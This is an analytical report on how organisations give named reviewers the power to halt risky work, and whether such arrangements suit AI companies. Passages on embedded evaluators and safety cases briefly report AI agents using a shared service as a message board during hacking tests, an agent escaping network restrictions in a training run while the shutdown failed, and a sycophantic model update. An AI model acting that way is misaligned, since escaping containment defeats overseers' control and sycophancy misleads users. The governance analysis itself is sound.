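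### What the arrangements have in common

Four features recur in these arrangements: a named person, a defined scope, a budget and career outside the product line, and a default of no, meaning nothing happens until that person agrees. No two combine them in quite the same way.

| Arrangement | Who can refuse | Scope of the decision | Independence from those who want to proceed | If nobody decides |
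|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | Programme manager, technical authority or safety office | Keeping water out and recovering from flooding | Separate offices, some under the certifying official | The submarine stays in port |
| NASA's technical authority | Engineering, safety or medical specialists | Technical requirements and residual risk | Outside the programme's chain of command | The risk lacks the required agreement |
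| Qualified Person | The person certifying the batch | Whether one batch meets its licence and manufacturing standards | Works for the manufacturer or importer | The batch stays in quarantine |
| Senior Managers Regime | Regulators can refuse the manager's appointment | The manager's written responsibilities | Managers often run the business they answer for | The appointment waits, but products can launch |
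| Carrier flight deck | Anyone on deck | The flying under way at that moment | Same ship and chain of command, but no penalty for a mistaken halt | Flying continues |

All five have a defined scope. This makes refusal easier, because the person doesn't have to prove that the whole project is a bad idea. A SUBSAFE reviewer can reject a missing weld record without judging whether the Navy needs the submarine that month. The disadvantage is that no one is responsible for dangers that fall outside every reviewer's scope.

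Organisations compromise on independence more often than on any other feature. The carrier protects the sailor from punishment instead of making the sailor independent, which works because the halt is short and officers can soon see whether it was justified. An engineer who delays a launch for months may never be able to show that she was right, so a promise not to punish her isn't enough. She needs further protection, such as a manager and a promotion board outside the project.

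A default of no also requires people to review and approve the work. Sullivan told Congress that staff cuts made him worry about whether the Navy could keep providing adequate technical support and oversight. If an office must sign off before work can proceed but has too few engineers, it will either delay harmless work or start approving work without checking it.

### Success stories and the failures left out

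Researchers chose several of these examples because they had gone well, so the features they share may not be what made them safe. Suppose 200 organisations each have a 5% chance of a disaster every year, whatever their rules. After 20 years, about 72 will have had none (200 × 0.95²⁰). Anyone who studied only those 72 would find habits in common and might conclude that the habits had prevented disasters, when the organisations had just been lucky.

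Research on "high-reliability organisations", the carrier study's term for hazardous organisations with few accidents, is especially open to this criticism. Roberts defined them as organisations that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any organisation still in business would qualify, because one can imagine it failing at any moment. They would instead compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period, and they note that carrier landings have a relatively high rate. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original studies looked at parts of larger organisations, which might not resemble the whole. The carrier Enterprise, for example, handled landings carefully but ran aground off San Diego.

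A fair test needs organisations that had the same features and failed anyway, such as NASA before Challenger. Named people there signed certificates at four levels, each with a defined scope, so signatures alone are not enough. NASA lacked independence and, on the night of the teleconference, a default of no. One case cannot prove that these made the difference, but SUBSAFE also suggests that they matter, and that evidence is less prone to survivorship bias because it compares the same navy before and after a change in its rules.

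### Accidents that no signature prevents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, which he called interactive complexity, and trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, which he called tight coupling. Operators then face a failure they don't understand and have no time to work it out.

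On this view, extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding parts that interact and by encouraging people to take more risks. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Backups can also fail for the same reason as each other. A Lockheed airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the O-rings off each engine. Human reviewers who rely on the same evidence can all make the same mistake too.

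Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested Perrow's ideas on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Few organisations have had more discipline, more duplicate checks or a stronger reason to avoid mistakes, yet he found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear on a fence for an intruder and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway. Sagan also argued that a strong culture can hide errors, because loyal members protect the organisation's reputation and their own careers. If so, an organisation may have a clean record partly because people chose not to report errors.

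Rochlin and colleagues accepted that both experience and theory supported Perrow's view, but replied that carriers perform thousands of dangerous operations safely despite tight coupling and severe time pressure. They credited people who watch one another's work, share skills and train continually. They thought even rapid crew turnover helped, because newcomers kept questioning routines that a settled crew might have stopped noticing. They did not claim that this made accidents impossible, and their warning about shortened training shows that they thought the safety could easily be lost.

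Dulac and colleagues think both sides misread the evidence. Carriers can delay or divert aircraft, and air traffic controllers keep planes far apart in separate sectors, so neither system is as tightly coupled as the reply assumes, and their safety supports Perrow's theory. But Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he treated redundancy as the only engineering remedy. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify a system or separate its parts. Dulac and colleagues would give junior staff less freedom in complicated systems than the carrier researchers suggest. A sailor acting alone can only call off a landing, and doing so is nearly always safe. People who make other kinds of decisions alone may not see how those decisions combine. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, those responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable did not know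 how their choices interacted.

Dulac and colleagues also argue that the carriers could easily put safety first in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying without serious consequences. Rochlin and colleagues instead saw a constant tension between safety and the pace of operations. Dulac and colleagues cite the grounding of the Enterprise as an effect of combat stress, but the ship ran aground during a training exercise, so the case is better evidence that ordinary pressure is enough to cause an accident.

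Perrow's objection is weaker before a launch than after it. A submarine can stay in port, or a batch in quarantine, while people work out what they don't understand, and requiring approval gives them time to do so. But approval doesn't prevent interactions that appear only once the system is running. The Navy therefore controls every later repair inside the SUBSAFE boundary, requires the people who authorise, perform and certify the work to sign for it, and inspects critical parts throughout the submarine's life.

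## Would such arrangements work in an AI company?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this. The dispute reflects the difficulty any organisation has in keeping its safety reviewers both close enough to the work to notice a danger and independent enough to insist that it be addressed.

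According to the newspaper, OpenAI broke up its preparedness team at the end of July and gave areas such as biology and hacking to senior staff in separate teams. Dent (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same denial.

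TNW points out that the disagreement is over whether the people doing the work still form a team, and that nobody disputes the division of the work by subject. OpenAI said in its statement that they share a manager, but not who controls their budgets and promotions, which would matter more than whether they are called a team.

The reported change followed a wider reorganisation in July, when Johannes Heidecke left as head of safety systems. An executive in charge of both research and safety was to take over his role, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". It also quotes a source who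 told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" about the company's focus. OpenAI still slowed the release of Astra in August, so somebody there could hold a model back after the reorganisation.

### Separate safety staff, or safety staff inside the teams

Members of a separate team can defend an unwelcome finding because the managers who want the launch don't control their careers. Safety staff who work inside research and product teams hear about problems earlier, when they are easier to fix. TNW gives another argument for integration: a central team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on.

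Some invented figures show the trade-off. Suppose a separate team notices 50% of serious problems and presses an objection in 90% of those cases. Staff inside the product teams notice 80% but press an objection in only half of those cases, because they depend on the colleagues they would be delaying. The separate team then presses objections to 45% of all serious problems, and the inside staff to 40%. If the inside staff had the same protection as the separate team and pressed objections as often, they would do so for 72%.

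Both weaknesses appear in the older cases. Some of Boeing's authorised representatives, who worked among its engineers, had documents about the pilot's slow reaction to MCAS, but apparently nobody told the FAA. Rodney Rocha's team had the expertise to assess the damage to Columbia, but the shuttle's managers never asked the team whether it needed photographs.

A company can seat safety staff with the product teams and have someone outside those teams hire them, set their pay and hear their objections. OpenAI's arrangement may work this way if Jain has those powers. It would work less well if her superior were under pressure to launch, which is more likely when one executive oversees both research and safety.

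### No agreed pass mark, and a new model every few months

Reviewers in the older industries have two advantages over reviewers at an AI company. They can compare a weld with a standard, or a batch of medicine with its licence, and what they approve changes little afterwards.

AI models have no comparable standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) identifies unresolved problems at every stage of managing the risk, from setting objectives to choosing safeguards. It attributes these to a lack of stable scientific consensus, and adds that some safety practices AI companies are adopting may undermine established methods. Without a standard, a reviewer can show that a model did badly on a test but can't show that the result is bad enough to stop the launch.

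Models also change quickly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that major releases come about every 110 days. Smaller updates, like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic, come in between. By the time a reviewer publishes a finding, customers may be using a different model.

Narrower questions avoid part of this problem. People can agree on whether everyone whose approval the rules require has given it, even when they disagree about whether the model is safe enough. The answer also doesn't depend on the model's current version.

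### An auditor who reports to the board

Internal auditors check whether an organisation's controls work. They report to the board, which also approves their work plan, so an executive can't easily hide their findings. Listed companies, financial firms and public bodies routinely have them. AI companies already pay outsiders to test models and certify their security, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks whether the companies comply with their safety frameworks.

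They compare three things an auditor could examine.

| Subject of the audit | Examples | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Tests for dangerous abilities, filters that block harmful answers | Fast | High | High |
| The systems around it | Access controls, logs, monitoring, incident response | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Release reviews, escalation, overrides, board oversight | Slowly | Low | Low |

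Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it has both of the difficulties above. Auditing governance largely avoids them, because decision rules change less often than models and an auditor can compare what people did with what the rules required.

An audit of this kind could have caught the unapproved GPT-4 features. Helen Toner discovered them by asking for proof of approval, which an auditor would do routinely. If one launch in ten lacked its required approval, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The sample must come from a record of who gained access to which model, though. An auditor who started from the reviewers' own files would miss Microsoft's test in India, because that test never reached the reviewers.

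An audit would probably not have caught the sycophantic update, because OpenAI carried out its usual checks and the managers who discounted the testers' unease had the authority to do so.

Gomez and colleagues describe several trade-offs in setting up such a function. Auditors who can read code and logs give better assurance, but everyone with access adds to the risk of a leak. Using the company's own staff reduces that risk but makes the auditors less independent. The authors favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists and limits what each can see. Frequent audits interrupt the people being checked, while annual audits would miss about three major releases in between, so the authors suggest auditing different things at different intervals.

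Internal auditors tell the board how well the launch process works, usually after the launches in question, and have no part in the go/no-go decision. The board then has to act on their findings. A board that depends on a popular chief executive may find that difficult, although a written finding would give it something more concrete to show staff and investors than OpenAI's directors offered in 2023.

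### Outside evaluators with desks inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic began such an arrangement with METR in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic cannot block publication. It may ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such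 as customer data and details of a model's architecture, but METR can say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies also have a business partnership. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators objected in an open letter to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. The objection is sound, since a harsh report could cost Accenture far more than the evaluation fee.

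On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House accord, which sets a weaker standard than Altman's promise.

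Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to working with outside assessors. Whoever is right, staff who are unsure which conversations could get them dismissed will tell an evaluator less. A written rule on what they may share would help, and Anthropic has gone some way towards one by encouraging staff to treat METR's researchers like colleagues who work on the same risks.

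Of the failures, embedded evaluators are most likely to have caught the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught it, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound for a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. An evaluator who had seen the alert of 27 June could have asked, before hacking tests resumed on 7 July, why agents had been using a shared service as a message board. But six people can't read every alert, so the evaluators would have needed some luck or a rule that serious alerts go to them automatically.

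Embedded evaluators cope well with fast-changing models because they are present when the changes happen. The lack of a pass mark is harder to deal with. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer make specific safety claims, which the evaluators then try to verify or disprove. For example, if a company claims that it monitors every internal use of a model, one unmonitored session disproves the claim, whatever anyone thinks about acceptable risk. A company might avoid making the claim it is least sure of, so evaluators should be able to add their own.

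Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. But those inspectors are backed by a regulator's legal powers, while METR's influence comes from what it publishes. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. A company could give them weight without giving evaluators a veto by agreeing not to launch until the person with the final say had responded to the findings in writing.

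### Arguing that a training run is safe before it continues

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use under stated conditions. OpenAI wants one before a large training run continues, but in late September it was still working out what one should contain.

In a safety case for a run that trains agents to use computers, the main claim might be that the agents cannot affect anything outside the company. The safety case would need evidence that the network blocks outside connections, that skilled people had tried to get out and failed, and that staff could stop the run quickly if the agents did get out. If the evidence for any of these points was missing, the run would wait, just as the Navy's rule keeps a submarine without its records in port.

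Requiring a safety case for training runs might have caught the incident of 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past its network restrictions and the automatic shutdown failed. Anyone asked to prove that the shutdown worked would have had to try it. But the Hugging Face break-in came from a test of hacking ability, so a rule that applied only to training would have missed it. Long tests in which agents can use tools need a safety case too.

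People who need a particular conclusion tend to collect evidence for it. In its safety case for MCAS, Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly, despite a contrary result from its own simulator. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to challenge a safety case before executives accept it.

Somebody must still decide how convincing the case has to be, and without an agreed standard that person has a lot of freedom. A model also changes throughout its training, so a case that was sound in the first week may be wrong by the eighth. The people who write the case could set limits in advance, such as a score on a hacking test, beyond which the case lapses and the training run stops. The same case could later support the decision to give the model to staff.

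### What the law and the accord require

The binding rules mostly require AI companies to write down their procedures and let somebody check them. The rules leave the final launch decision to the company.

| Rule | Binding, and from when | Bearing on the go/no-go decision | Earlier failure it might have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 8 | For companies that sign the code. Enforcement of the underlying law began in August 2026 | Indirect. The board hears how well the company manages risk | OpenAI's directors not knowing that Microsoft's test had skipped review |
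| California's SB 53 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | The company must publish and follow its own process for deciding | An exemption from review like the one Mira Murati checked |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, as state law | Indirect, through safety audits | GPT-4 features without approval |
| White House accord | No. Companies have agreed dates of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Indirect, through reports to a board committee | Leaders not knowing about the alert of 27 June |
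| FRONTIER Act | No. It is a bill in Congress | The government could suspend a launch or internal use | The order against Fable 5, which gave no details of the concern |

Commitment 8 comes closest to requiring an internal audit. According to Gomez and colleagues, signatories must make someone responsible for assessing whether they handle severe risks adequately, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The companies choose who does the assessment and how.

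SB 53 bears more directly on launches. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and it must follow that framework. If the framework requires a review, an executive who wrongly exempts a model may expose the company to a penalty as well as breaking an internal rule. But the law doesn't specify who should decide, so OpenAI can leave the decision with its chief executive.

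Illinois went further by requiring safety audits, and in October 2026 California created a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Few people are yet qualified to do this work. Validation may help with that problem, but it can't establish how much risk is too much.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. It has four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee receives reports from the others and must ensure that the company fixes what they find. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants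 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

On 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines of the end of 2026 for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for their controls. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date too, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The four layers would give the board several ways to learn that an alert had been ignored. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so six companies could pass six different audits. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, already has more power than the accord calls for. The standards that the signatories have promised to develop together could help define what counts as passing an audit, though Crowell & Moring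 warn that such cooperation may raise antitrust concerns.

### A federal power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would create the strongest of these powers, but it is a long way from becoming law. Its sponsors introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and it went to committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). OpenAI has backed it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

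Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting the bill. She may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump remains president and has resisted new rules on AI. If Congress does not pass the bill before its present term ends in January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

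The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the July version. Large developers would publish a framework that covered decisions on release and internal use, and an independent auditor would check every year whether they followed it. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed verifier with access at any time to unredacted records. A verifier who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

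Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify it. Anthropic had none of these protections when the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 in June. The bill might not have prevented that order, because it restricts only federal action taken on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and officials might still have used export controls and cited another reason.

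Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose that two models each carry a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $10 billion. On a simple reading, the one with expected benefits of $50 billion would pass and the one with expected benefits of $5 billion would fail, even though both pose the same danger to the public. The test would therefore allow the most risk from the models that developers most want to launch. It also relies on estimates of benefit and risk, and two competent verifiers' estimates could easily differ by a factor of 100.

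The July version would also stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for frontier AI, a clause aimed at laws like those in California and Illinois. According to Lau and colleagues, the rewritten version would override only state laws less strict than the bill.

Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal of October 2026 would affect the go/no-go decision more directly. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, independent auditors would have to verify that a developer met federal safeguards before it released a covered model, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, would write the standards. This is the closest American proposal to the European rule that keeps medicine in quarantine until someone certifies it. The agency would first have to settle on standards, which researchers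 have not yet agreed on. It would also need to define which changes count as a new release. If an audit took six weeks and a company updated its model every two weeks, three more versions would be ready by the time the auditors finished the first.
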